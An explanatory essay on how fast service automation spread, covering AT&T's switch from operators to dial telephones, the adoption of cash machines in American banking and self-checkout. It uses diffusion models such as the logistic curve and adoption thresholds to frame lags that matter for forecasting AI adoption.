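# Kiosks, ATMs and self-checkout as evidence on how fast automation diffuses

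## Measuring how long a new technology takes to spread

Self-service machines let customers complete a transaction that once needed an employee. Familiar examples are the cash machine (automated teller machine, or ATM), the supermarket self-checkout and the ordering kiosk in a fast-food restaurant. An older example is the dial telephone, which let callers make connections that operators had made for them. Several of these machines worked for years or even decades before most customers used them, and some shops later removed theirs. Economists call the spread of a technology across firms, places and users its diffusion. The deployment lag is the time between when a machine can do a task and when it does that task in a large share of cases.

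People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how long that lag will be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need a further three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out two positions. The first is that regulation, liability and the work of reorganising firms will delay adoption however capable the systems become. The second is that the old precedents may not apply, because a capable enough AI system could speed up its own installation. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), AI reached in two years a level of adoption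 that took the internet about five, but this does not settle the disagreement, because adoption could still slow.

Machines that can do a job often go unused, and the record of service automation may help explain why and predict how long this will last for AI. The machines did narrow tasks, so we can say with some confidence when they became good enough. After that, price, the need to reorganize the business around the machine, customers' habits, employees' opposition or the law might have slowed adoption. Some of these obstacles apply to AI more than others. A rule that a person must be present may matter a great deal for AI, but the cost of an ATM and the cash inside it has little bearing on software.

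### Five dates

Any lag runs between two dates, and a technology offers at least five to choose from:

1. the invention, when someone shows that the principle works;
2. the first reliable version, which does the task dependably in a trial;
3. the first commercial use;
4. wide adoption;
5. a visible change in employment.

Factories can start using a technology before a reliable version is available. Inventors had built electric motors by the 1830s. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates their first use in American manufacturing to about 1883, two years before Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower. By 1920 electricity had overtaken steam as the main source of power for factory machinery, and in 1929 motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving it. Hours worked in manufacturing more than tripled between 1879 and 1919, then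 fell by about 5% over the next ten years while output rose by 64%.

Electric motors took more than 80 years to overtake steam in factories if one counts from their invention, and 35 if one counts from Sprague's motor. Counting from the First World War, when electricity from utilities became much cheaper, to 1929 gives about 12 to 15 years. These figures all describe the same motors in the same factories, so a claim that a technology "took forty years" means little without a start date and an end date.

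Wide adoption is also ambiguous because a firm adopts a technology when it first installs it, but may then use it for few or many of its transactions. This intensity of use can keep rising long after adoption has stopped. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) separated the two using OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold in total and about fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025. From a starting level of 1, the total therefore rose by about 6 and existing customers' share of it by about 3, so a count of adopting firms would have missed about half of the growth.

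### The S-curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as it nears a ceiling. Much of the economics of this S-curve goes back to a study of maize. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted curves to the use of hybrid seed, which breeders obtain by crossing genetically unlike plants, in each American state and in smaller crop-reporting districts. The curve he chose was the logistic, which in its simplest form is

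s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of potential users who have the technology at time t, t0 is the date when that share reaches one half, r is the growth rate per year, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. A larger r makes the curve steeper, and a later t0 shifts it to the right without changing its shape.

The time adoption takes follows from r alone. Rearranging the formula gives

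ln(s/(1 - s)) = r(t - t0)

so the logarithm of the odds of having adopted rises along a straight line, by r each year. At a share of 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and their logarithm is -2.197. At 90% they are 9 to 1 and it is +2.197. The line has to climb the difference, 4.394, and going from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 4.39/r years: 22 years if r is 0.2, and 4.4 years if r is 1.

Electric motors provide a fair test of the logistic curve. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reproduces figures from the economic historian Paul David showing that the motors supplied less than 5% of factory mechanical drive around 1900. A logistic curve drawn through 5% in 1900 and 78% in 1929 has a growth rate, r, of about 0.145 per year, so it takes some 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Although fitted to only two points, the curve comes fairly close to the actual share in 1919: it gives 45%, and *General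 Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports just over 50%.

The simple formula assumes that everyone eventually adopts. Where some never do, one multiplies it by a ceiling, K. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) reported that by 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt but had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. He attributed this to low and variable yields, which made the seed profitable only on better or irrigated land. Forecasters cannot determine the ceiling from the first few years of data, however carefully they fit the curve. While the share is still small, the curve is almost exactly exponential, and a high ceiling with a late midpoint produces the same early numbers as a low ceiling with an early one.

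Starting dates can mislead too. Breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for each locality, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that level until after 1948. That gap of a dozen years overstates southern farmers' reluctance, because they reached 10% within a few years of getting suitable seed. They did adopt more slowly once they had begun, for reasons that come next. When such regions are combined, the national figure can rise slowly for decades even though many places switched quickly.

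### Why people adopt at different times

Griliches chose the logistic curve because it summarised his data well. He offered no theory of why farmers did not all switch at once, and he later called time in his curve "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption rises over the years but the equation does not explain why. Economists have since proposed two main explanations.

The first is the spread of information. Edwin Mansfield built a model of imitation between firms in 1961 and tested it on twelve innovations in four industries. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, gives its logic. Suppose a share P of the population has adopted, and people meet at random. The chance that a meeting brings an adopter together with a non-adopter is proportional to P(1 - P), and some fixed fraction of the people who learn of the technology in this way take it up. Adoption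 then grows at the rate

dP/dt = nP(1 - P)

where n measures how readily contact turns into adoption. The solution of this equation is the logistic curve, with n in the place of r. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade.

Corn farmers behaved somewhat like this. They doubted the new hybrid seed, and almost none planted their whole acreage with it the first time they tried it. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high, and farmers switched fastest in those places. Griliches argued that a large difference is both worth more and quicker to notice.

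The second mechanism can slow adoption even when every potential buyer knows about the technology. David had developed it in the 1960s to explain why Midwestern farmers were slow to buy mechanical reapers before the Civil War. A reaper costs about the same whatever the size of the farm, but the wages it saves grow with the acreage. If the machine costs F a year and saves w per acre, it is worth buying only on farms with more than F/w acres of grain, so the largest farms adopt it first. The threshold falls when wages rise relative to the price of the machine or when the design improves, and the reaper then becomes worth buying on the next largest farms. Because most farms are mid-sized, a steadily falling threshold brings in a few large farms, then many mid-sized ones, then the few small ones that remain, so adoption again follows an S-curve.

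Most of the models that generate a logistic curve fit the same data equally well, as David points out, so the shape of an adoption curve is no evidence about its cause. If lack of information is the obstacle, demonstrations and publicity will speed up adoption, but if the threshold is the obstacle, only a cheaper or better machine or more expensive labour will. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether late adopters knew about the machine. A supermarket chain almost certainly knew about self-checkout once its competitors had installed it, so the threshold account is the more plausible explanation for its decision. Lack of information may still explain why shoppers who had never used self-checkout were slow to adopt it.

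Mansfield's later survey, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, gives a less tidy account than either model. He reported that in coal, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years from the first commercial use of an important new technique for all the major firms to begin using it. Profitability and the size of the investment explained much of the variation. But he also listed the need for new kinds of knowledge and behaviour, the need for several organisations to act together, and trade union policies. Some locals of the painters' union, for example, refused to use the spray gun.

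### Rebuilding the factory

Even a new type of seed could require farmers to make other changes. Hybrid corn needed more fertiliser, and therefore tanks to hold it. It also needed more water, which might mean a new well, and the extra nutrients fed the weeds too. When a new technology yields little without changes in jobs, layout, suppliers or rules, those changes are called organisational complementarities. The best-known example is the switch to electricity in American factories, as described by David.

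In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to rows of machines below. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. Most of the first factory owners to buy electric motors put one where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which was only a modest improvement. In textile mills, as Devine describes, a single large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft ("group drive"), and eventually they gave each machine its own motor ("unit drive"). Unit drive made the overhead shafts unnecessary, so engineers could lay out a light, single-storey building in the order in which materials moved through it, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

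Factory electrification took until the 1920s partly because electricity was expensive, but mostly, David and Wright argue, because it was unprofitable to scrap serviceable plants designed around steam or water power. Productivity gains came with the new factory buildings. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Employers also had a separate reason to reorganise, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and this change in the labour market.

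### Work that moves to the customer

Self-service leaves some of the work to the customer, whereas a motor replaces a steam engine outright. This shift doesn't require a machine. Grocery shoppers used to hand a list to a clerk, who fetched, measured and packed the goods. In 1916 Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly shop, where customers took packaged goods from the shelves themselves. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025) places self-checkout in this tradition, since the customer scans and bags, unpaid and untrained, while an employee stands by to help and to watch for theft. Its evidence is 22 interviews with current and former cashiers, which are useful for learning what the remaining work is like but not for estimating how many cashiers a shop still needs. The customer's share of the work also varies from machine to machine. An automatic telephone exchange, for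 example, connects the call and leaves the caller only the dialling.

Moving work from paid staff to customers raises productivity as it is usually measured, by output per paid hour. Suppose a cashier takes two minutes to scan a basket and a customer takes three. The shop saves two paid minutes. The customer would have spent two minutes at the till anyway, so self-checkout takes them one minute longer, or saves them time if there was a queue. Whether anybody is better off overall depends on customers' time, which doesn't appear in company accounts.

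The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that displaces workers but raises productivity little. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also lowers costs, which can raise sales and incomes and so create work elsewhere. A so-so technology saves too little to make up for the displacement. Their stock example is self-checkout, which Acemoglu called "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device" in MIT News' *Study: Automation drives income inequality*. The study discussed there covered automation across 49 industries, so his description of self-checkout is more a judgement than a measurement. An MIT task force report, quoted in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, says the kiosks probably do raise productivity somewhat, since firms would otherwise have kept their cashiers.

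The threshold account explains how both remarks can be true. A firm installs a machine as soon as it is slightly cheaper than the worker. If a cashier costs a dollar per basket and the machine costs 95 cents, the machine takes over the cashier's whole task, but the firm gains only five cents per basket. Any technology that has only just crossed a firm's threshold is therefore so-so for that firm. Five cents' worth of unscanned groceries per basket would wipe out the gain.

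## Telephone operators and automatic switching

American telephone companies could buy automatic switches in the 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, still used operators to connect local calls in a few places in the 1970s. The task looks easy to automate because it was narrow and repetitive, and AT&T had ample capital and made its own equipment.

### The switchboard and the dial

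On a manual system, every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. When somebody wanted to make a call, a small lamp lit up in front of an "A" operator. She asked for the number and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the circuit by plugging in a cord. In large cities a third operator sometimes had to link the two exchanges. At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour. She also timed the calls and wrote the tickets the company used to bill its customers. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls and helped callers who had given a wrong number.

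Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls. In the version that became standard, the caller turned a dial on the telephone, which sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange to complete a circuit to the right telephone. Callers now had to know the number and enter it themselves. The historian Kenneth Lipartito told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that with automatic switching "the customer was actually doing work".

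### Ninety years in three parts

The fullest account of what happened next is *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), titled *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* in a 2022 draft. Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives, census records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, from which they dated each city's first "cutover", when technicians disconnected the manual switchboard and connected the automatic one.

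AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902, but its early trials showed no significant savings and no better service than operators. The machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until around 1917. AT&T's engineers then advised its regional companies to automate local calls in large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of the AT&T system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed in June 1978.

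The 90 years therefore consist of about 28 years before the machine was good enough for a big city, 23 more until most telephones used it, and 38 more until the rest did. The 23-year period is the most relevant to how long a working technology takes to spread. The shares for 1930 and 1940 imply a logistic growth rate of about 0.116 a year, or about 38 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about 30 for electric motors in factories. The normal pace may have been faster, because AT&T planned few conversions during the Depression.

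Whether an automatic switch was good enough also depended on where it was used. Independent telephone companies, which entered the market after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894, installed Strowger's equipment years before AT&T did. They used it especially in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to keep an operator on duty all night. Connecting a few hundred telephones in one town was simpler than connecting several exchanges in one city, so a switch that worked for the town could be inadequate for the city.

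### One task among many

Even with a reliable switch, AT&T could not simply replace its operators, because it had designed its telephones, directories, billing and prices on the assumption that a person would connect each call. Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with all or nearly all of a firm's other activities.

Before automatic switching, callers in a city with several exchanges asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits. They could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the numbers. A caller who wanted the Main exchange could then dial M, A and I before the four digits. The company also had to issue new directories and telephones, build equipment to pass calls between manual and automatic exchanges, and find other ways to time calls and help callers in difficulty. It used newspapers,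 radio, cinema advertisements and demonstrations to teach the public to dial. Preparing a single exchange usually took two or three years, although the cutover itself took a few minutes, often at midnight on a Saturday.

These are organisational complementarities of the kind that slowed factory electrification, and Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how they can block a machine that is better at its own task. Suppose that each of the firm's activities combines a task of its own with switching. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2, and using the same method for both, manual or automatic, lowers it by a further β. Starting from a cost of 1, the activity costs:

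- 1 - β if both tasks are manual;
- 1 - α/2 if only switching is automatic;
- 1 - α - β if both are automatic.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating switching alone makes the firm worse off, as it does whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything gives the lowest running cost, but the firm must pay to change every activity and may not recover that money if the market is small.

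The model assumes that matching methods matter, so evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere, and the best is the archival record of what AT&T had to change. Feigenbaum and Gross also compared telephone employment before and after cutovers in cities of up to 100,000 people. The number of women operators fell by about 36% (they describe the estimate, -0.443 in logarithms, as nearly 50%). The number of electricians also fell, while the numbers of electrical engineers, clerks, mechanics and managers rose. Conversion therefore changed more than the switchboard, but these figures cannot show how many years the need for those changes delayed AT&T, because each compares a city before its cutover with the same city afterwards.

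### Why large exchanges came first

By the 1920s AT&T had a method for converting exchanges to automatic switching that it could repeat from city to city, so the reorganisation involved does not easily explain why the conversion took another half-century to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay mostly to the economics of small exchanges.

A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q - 1)/2 possible connections, which is already more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators in a large city had to learn more exchange names and reach more switchboard positions, and more calls had to pass through several hands. If manual service costs c per possible connection and automatic service costs c', automation saves roughly (c - c')Q²/2. It covers a fixed cost F when

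Q > √(2F/(c - c'))

Like the mechanical reaper, automatic switching is worthwhile only above a certain size, but its savings grow with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with ten times as many subscribers saves a hundred times as much. The threshold therefore falls slowly, because the fixed cost must fall a hundredfold relative to the saving per connection before the machine is worthwhile in a town one-tenth the size.

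The formula probably exaggerates, because operators connected only the calls people made, not all the calls they might have made. The industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed its first dial telephones. National averages could hide rising costs in the biggest cities, though, and the order of adoption fits the basic argument well. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, which leaves out New York, had at least partly converted. The figure was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest. Over 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, so a technology that paid only in cities was far from reaching the whole country, and Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it converted.

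### Monopoly, cheap labour and immature equipment

A 1913 settlement with the Justice Department had in effect made AT&T a regulated monopoly, and a monopolist may feel little pressure to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation gave AT&T a reason to automate. Regulators limited its return on capital, so buying expensive equipment helped it justify higher charges, and newspapers often reported a rate increase alongside a cutover. They add that Britain's transition from its first automatic exchange to its last manual one lasted from 1912 to 1976, and Australia's from 1912 to 1991. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison is evidence against blaming American regulation for slow automation, but it is little evidence about the effect of monopoly in general.

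Before 1913, competition did little to hurry AT&T toward automatic switching. Independent companies had won about half the market by 1907, yet AT&T kept its operators. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *The “Hello Girls”* quotes Lipartito, who writes that the company had committed itself to manual work and dropped its "longstanding opposition" to automatic switching only after the First World War. The independents' earlier start with automatic switching may even support the argument about integral tasks, since a new company could plan its service around the dial.

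Automatic switching was more attractive when operators were expensive, and by the late 1910s AT&T was complaining of rising wages and a shortage of suitable operators. Most operators were young women, and up to 40% left each year. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) tested whether cities where young women were already in demand converted first, as they should have if labour costs decided the matter. They found no such pattern in young women's employment rates, whereas a city's population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other characteristic they tested. Wages could still have been a reason for AT&T's change of policy in 1917, because a nationwide rise would have affected every city at once.

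Organised labour did not prevent automatic switching either. Cities whose operators had unionised by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have had a cutover by 1940. Conversions went ahead even though AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its prices and its executives faced union representatives at congressional hearings on the lost jobs.

The strongest rival explanation for the years before 1917 is that the equipment was immature. AT&T's own tests had found the machines inadequate, and adopting them sooner might have made service worse. This explanation is hard to separate from the organisational one, however, because part of the problem was that the machines could not work with the rest of the system, including the manual exchanges that would remain for decades. After 1917, immaturity mattered mainly through cost, since the switch worked but was still too expensive for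 small towns.

### What happened to the operators

The census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The number rose in the 1920s even though AT&T converted nearly a third of its telephones to automatic switching, because the network was growing and operators still handled long-distance calls and enquiries. The national total in 1930 therefore did not show the effects of automation in particular cities. *Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering-history wiki ETHW, puts the peak at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. That is surprisingly high compared with the 1940 census, and the two counts may not be comparable.

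The change was abrupt locally. In the second study, Feigenbaum and Gross found that a cutover to automatic switching immediately reduced the number of operators aged 16 to 25 by 50 to 80%. Connecting local calls was most of a junior operator's job, whereas a bank teller still has other duties when a cash machine takes over withdrawals.

To learn what happened to women already working as operators, they had to find the same women in censuses ten years apart, which was difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. Using family trees on FamilySearch, a genealogy website, they linked about 27,000 operators, or 17% of those they looked for, and weighted the sample to make it more representative. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and checked whether the gap between the two groups changed more in cities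 that had converted to automatic switching.

Ten years after a cutover, operators who had gone through it were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than those who had not. That was about a third of the rate, relative to their neighbours, at which they would otherwise have stayed in the job. The effect was largest for women over 25, who were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, those who had gone through a cutover were in occupations that paid about 5% less. That figure compares typical earnings in each occupation, so it leaves out any change in pay within an occupation. High turnover limited the damage, since many of the younger women would have left anyway.

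The next generation did better. Feigenbaum and Gross followed white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired from, in 2,845 cities, of which 261 had converted by 1940. Conversion eliminated nearly 2% of this group's jobs, but the share of the group in work barely changed. More became typists and secretaries, or worked in restaurants, which generally paid less. The growth in secretarial work came mostly from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer wanted. Cheaper telephone service is an unlikely explanation, because charges tended to rise.

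The evidence for a full recovery is weaker than the headline result suggests. The estimated change in the employment rate was 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, while the loss of operator jobs was 0.66 points. A fall in employment as large as the whole loss is therefore unlikely but can't be ruled out at the 5% level. The wage data cover only 1939 and are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% in either direction. In the cities that suffered most at the start of the Depression, young women's employment did fall after a cutover, so recovery also depended on other employers' hiring.

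## How cash machines spread through American banking

Cash machines reached the United States in 1969, but the number per person kept growing until the early 2000s. Banks installed them alongside tellers who still paid out money, so each customer chose whether to use the machine, and each of about 15,000 commercial banks chose whether to buy one. Banks could not switch all their customers over at once, as AT&T could when it converted a telephone exchange to automatic switching and every subscriber there had to start dialling.

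### The first machines

The Bankograph, designed by Luther Simjian, let customers deposit cash or cheques or pay a utility bill, and gave them a receipt, but it could not pay out cash. According to Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina*, First National City Bank (now Citibank) put it in several New York lobbies in 1960, though the trade association ATMIA gives the date as 1962. Because the machine was not burglarproof, the bank ran it only during normal banking hours, when tellers could do the same job. It did not last long. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The ATM is Dead. Long Live the ATM!*, Simjian supposedly said that its only users were prostitutes and gamblers who did not want to face a teller.

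On 27 June 1967, Barclays installed a machine in Enfield, north London, that paid out cash after hours, with a limit of £10 per withdrawal. A Swedish machine followed a week later and one from Westminster Bank a month later. British banks had a particular reason to want the machines, since the banking unions were pressing for branches to close on Saturdays. In September 1969, Chemical Bank installed a machine at its branch in Rockville Centre, New York.

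Cash dispensers were first used commercially in 1967, but dependable ones came later. The early machines broke down often, partly because their electronics had to work outdoors in all weather.

### What the cash dispenser lacked

Before handing over money, a teller checks who the customer is and whether the account can cover the withdrawal. Early cash machines checked identity poorly and did not check the account balance.

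At Barclays, the customer inserted a paper voucher resembling a cheque and typed a personal identification number (PIN), which the machine compared with the voucher. Other banks issued metal or plastic tokens that the machine kept and the bank posted back. In 1968 thieves in Sweden used a stolen token to take large sums from several machines. A plastic card with a magnetic stripe was more practical because the machine could read it and return it at once, and a PIN made a stolen card less useful.

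The first cash dispensers worked offline, so they could not check a customer's balance. They gave out a fixed sum, which the bank deducted from the account afterwards. According to *Product Innovation and Network Survival* (Hayashi and Wang, 2008), manufacturers had developed machines with a live connection to customers' accounts by the early 1970s. These machines could also take deposits, move money between accounts and give cash advances on credit cards. The early 1970s are therefore a better starting point than 1967 for measuring the deployment lag of the cash machine as Americans came to know it.

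### Persuading customers

Only 11 American banks had a cash machine in 1971, by the ATM Industry Association's count. Citibank made the best-known large purchase. It began installing machines across New York City in 1977 at a cost of $100 million, according to the trade publication ATM Marketplace.

Many customers were wary of the machines. A Detroit artist told *The New York Times* that year that they had swallowed several of her friends' cards, and that "the girl behind the window doesn't die in the middle of a transaction". In response, according to Smithsonian magazine, some banks gave away coupons for ice cream and hamburgers with their cards, or paid employees 25 to 75 cents for each customer they persuaded to try the machine. Others hired the *Star Trek* actor Leonard Nimoy to advertise it or gave it a name, such as "Buttons, the Personal Touch Teller". As many as 30% of Americans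 did not use a bank at all, often because their employers paid them in cash, and they could not use a cash machine until they opened an account.

Customers' reluctance to use the machines seems to have faded during the 1970s. The number of machines grew by an average of 34.8% a year between 1973 and 1981, or about elevenfold over the eight years, according to Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta figures that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced in *Retail Financial Services* (1984). The average number of transactions per machine also rose, when it should have fallen if banks had been installing machines faster than customers were willing to use them.

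Cash machines spread quickly, and customers accepted them mainly as an easier way to get cash. Withdrawals made up about three-quarters of transactions throughout 1974–1981, and 87.5% in 1989 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Rapid Rise of the ATM Card* (1990), although the machines had been able to take deposits for years. Electronic payments were still less than half of 1% of all payments in 1983, according to Berger and Humphrey's *The Role of Interstate Banking in the Diffusion of Electronic Payments Technology*, even though the firms developing them and the popular press had predicted during the 1960s and 1970s that cash and cheques would soon disappear.

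### Which banks bought first

Several economists have used duration models to study the order in which banks adopted cash machines. These models estimate the chance that a bank without a machine will install its first one in a given year, and how that chance varies with the bank's characteristics.

Large banks tended to adopt cash machines first, as the threshold account of adoption would predict. *The Determinants of Technology Adoption* (Hannan and McDowell, 1984) found this pattern after allowing for other differences between banks. It also found that banks adopted sooner in local markets where a few banks held most of the business, so market power did not make banks slow to automate. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, a later study of the same technology, found that banks in urban, high-wage markets were among the earlier adopters, which also fits the threshold account. Unlike AT&T, which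 planned for a national system, a bank could respond to wages in its own city.

In another study, Hannan and McDowell found that a bank was also more likely to adopt cash machines once its rivals had done so. The rivals' experience might have shown that the machines worked, or the bank might have feared losing customers. *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) provides some support for the second explanation, finding that banks had some success in using the machines to attract customers from competitors. Local markets became more concentrated when large banks adopted the machines and tended to become less concentrated when small banks did.

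A bank's size can affect its adoption of cash machines in two ways. A bank with many customers can spread the cost of its machines over more transactions. A bank with many branches can offer its customers more places to withdraw cash, which makes each customer's card more valuable. The second is a network effect, in which a technology becomes more valuable to each user as it gains locations or users. In *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects*, Saloner and Shepard (1995) set out to separate the two.

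A simplified version of their model shows how each works. Suppose a bank has n customers. Each gains a from being able to use a machine at all, and a further b(m) from being able to use machines at m locations, where b rises with m. The bank recovers a share λ of these gains through its charges, and the gains grow at a rate g a year as the technology improves. If the machines cost a fixed amount C a year, the bank should adopt at the first time t when

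λn[a + b(m)]e^(gt) ≥ C

Rearranging gives the adoption date:

t = (1/g) ln(C/(λn[a + b(m)]))

Doubling the number of customers brings the date forward by (ln 2)/g, or about seven years if g is 10%. More locations also bring it forward, by an amount that depends on how much customers value them. Treating the cost as fixed is a simplification, since more locations also need more machines.

Saloner and Shepard tested the idea on banks' adoption dates from 1972 to 1979, using the number of branches as a proxy for locations and the value of deposits as a proxy for customers. Among banks with the same deposits, those with more branches tended to install their first machine sooner. Higher deposits were also associated with earlier adoption, but the effect was smaller. The test is indirect, because a branch is only a likely site for a machine, but economies of scale alone can't easily explain the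 result, since they should depend on how much business a bank has rather than how many branches it has.

### Sharing machines

A bank with two branches could not build a large network of its own, but it could join a shared one. In a shared network, a central computer called a switch passes a withdrawal request from the machine's owner to the customer's bank and returns the answer. Banks began to form these networks in the early 1970s. According to Hayashi and Wang's data, there were about 120 by the mid-1980s, most of them regional.

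A shared network with few members offers few machines, so other banks have little reason to join unless they expect it to grow. When banks do expect growth, they join, and the network grows. *Network Externalities and Shared Electronic Banking Network Adoption* (McAndrews and Kauffman, 1992) examines this in Yankee 24, a network that Connecticut's nine largest banks founded in 1983. It opened to banks in the other five New England states in 1987, and about 47% of the banks in the sample joined over the next four years. Banks joined sooner as the network grew and in markets with more bank branches, where they could expect more machines.

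Yankee 24 grew throughout the period, from 789 machines at the end of 1986 to more than 4,000 by April 1991, so it is hard to separate the effect of its size from anything else that made joining more attractive each year. The comparison between markets is less affected by this problem. The joining fee was probably not the main obstacle, since it was never more than $5,000 and for much of the period was $50 or nothing.

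The number of networks fell to fewer than 30 by 2006. Hayashi and Wang attribute much of this to debit cards, which let customers pay in shops with the card they used for withdrawals. Shops and cardholders preferred a network with many members, so large networks were more likely to add debit payments and survive.

Some banks did not want to share their machines. A large bank that had paid for hundreds of them could use them to win customers from smaller rivals, but not if the rivals' customers could use them too. Some states required sharing by law. Wisconsin made banks open their machines to other institutions on equal terms, which helped to produce one of the first and largest shared networks. Iowa had a similar rule, and the historian Bátiz-Lazo (2018) notes that such rules threatened the plans of banks that had hoped to gain an advantage from their machines. Compulsory sharing made each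 machine more useful to the public but gave banks less reason to install them.

### Was a cash machine a branch?

Many states limited where a bank could open branches, mostly to protect local banks from larger competitors. Those limits applied to a cash machine only if it counted as a branch, and that classification changed several times.

The McFadden Act of 1927 let national banks, which hold federal charters, open branches only where state law allowed state-chartered banks to do so. It defined a branch to include any place of business "at which deposits are received, or checks paid, or money lent". In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that a bank's armoured car and its deposit box in a shopping area were both branches.

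In December 1974 the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, ruled that electronic terminals were a means of communication and therefore not branches. The ruling would have let national banks put them anywhere, even across state lines. By July 1975, 28 banks in 17 states had given notice of 155 terminals, according to the opinion in *Independent Bankers Ass'n of America v. Smith*. An association of more than 7,300 mostly smaller banks had sued to overturn the ruling, and it won in 1976. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a terminal was a branch if a national bank had "established (i.e., owned or rented)" it and gained a competitive advantage from it. Appeals courts elsewhere reached similar conclusions about terminals in Colorado, Missouri and Illinois.

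The Comptroller took the words "owned or rented" to mean that a bank could use somebody else's machine without opening a branch, and made this a formal regulation in 1982. In January 1983, Marine Midland Bank arranged for its customers to use a machine belonging to Wegmans, a supermarket chain, in Canandaigua, New York. State law barred outside banks from opening branches in a town of that size if another bank had its main office there. The local bank sued, and in 1984 a district court ordered Marine Midland to stop. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed that order in *Independent Bankers Association of New York State v. Marine Midland Bank* (1985). The court pointed out that the 1927 definition had become awkward. Wegmans could apparently cash a customer's cheque and telephone the bank to check the balance without anyone opening a branch, yet the local bank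 maintained that a machine doing the same thing was a branch.

In June 1986, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Independent Bankers Association of New York State v. Marine Midland Bank*. This left in place, without endorsing it, a lower court's 1985 ruling that a cash machine that a supermarket owned and several banks shared was not a branch. A machine that a national bank owned and had placed away from its existing offices could still be one. Smithsonian magazine, Bátiz-Lazo, and Hayashi and Wang mistakenly say that the Supreme Court decided in 1984 or 1985 that cash machines were not branches.

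In 1996 Congress amended the National Bank Act to exempt national banks' own off-site machines from branching law. The banks could already use other owners' machines without opening a branch, from 1976 in the Comptroller's view and from 1985 with the support of an appeals court. Iowa still tried to stop Bank One's Utah division from running its own machines in the state without a branch there. In 1999 another federal appeals court ruled against Iowa, holding that Congress had meant to free these machines from state regulation, as ATM Marketplace reported. In April 2000 the Supreme Court again declined to intervene.

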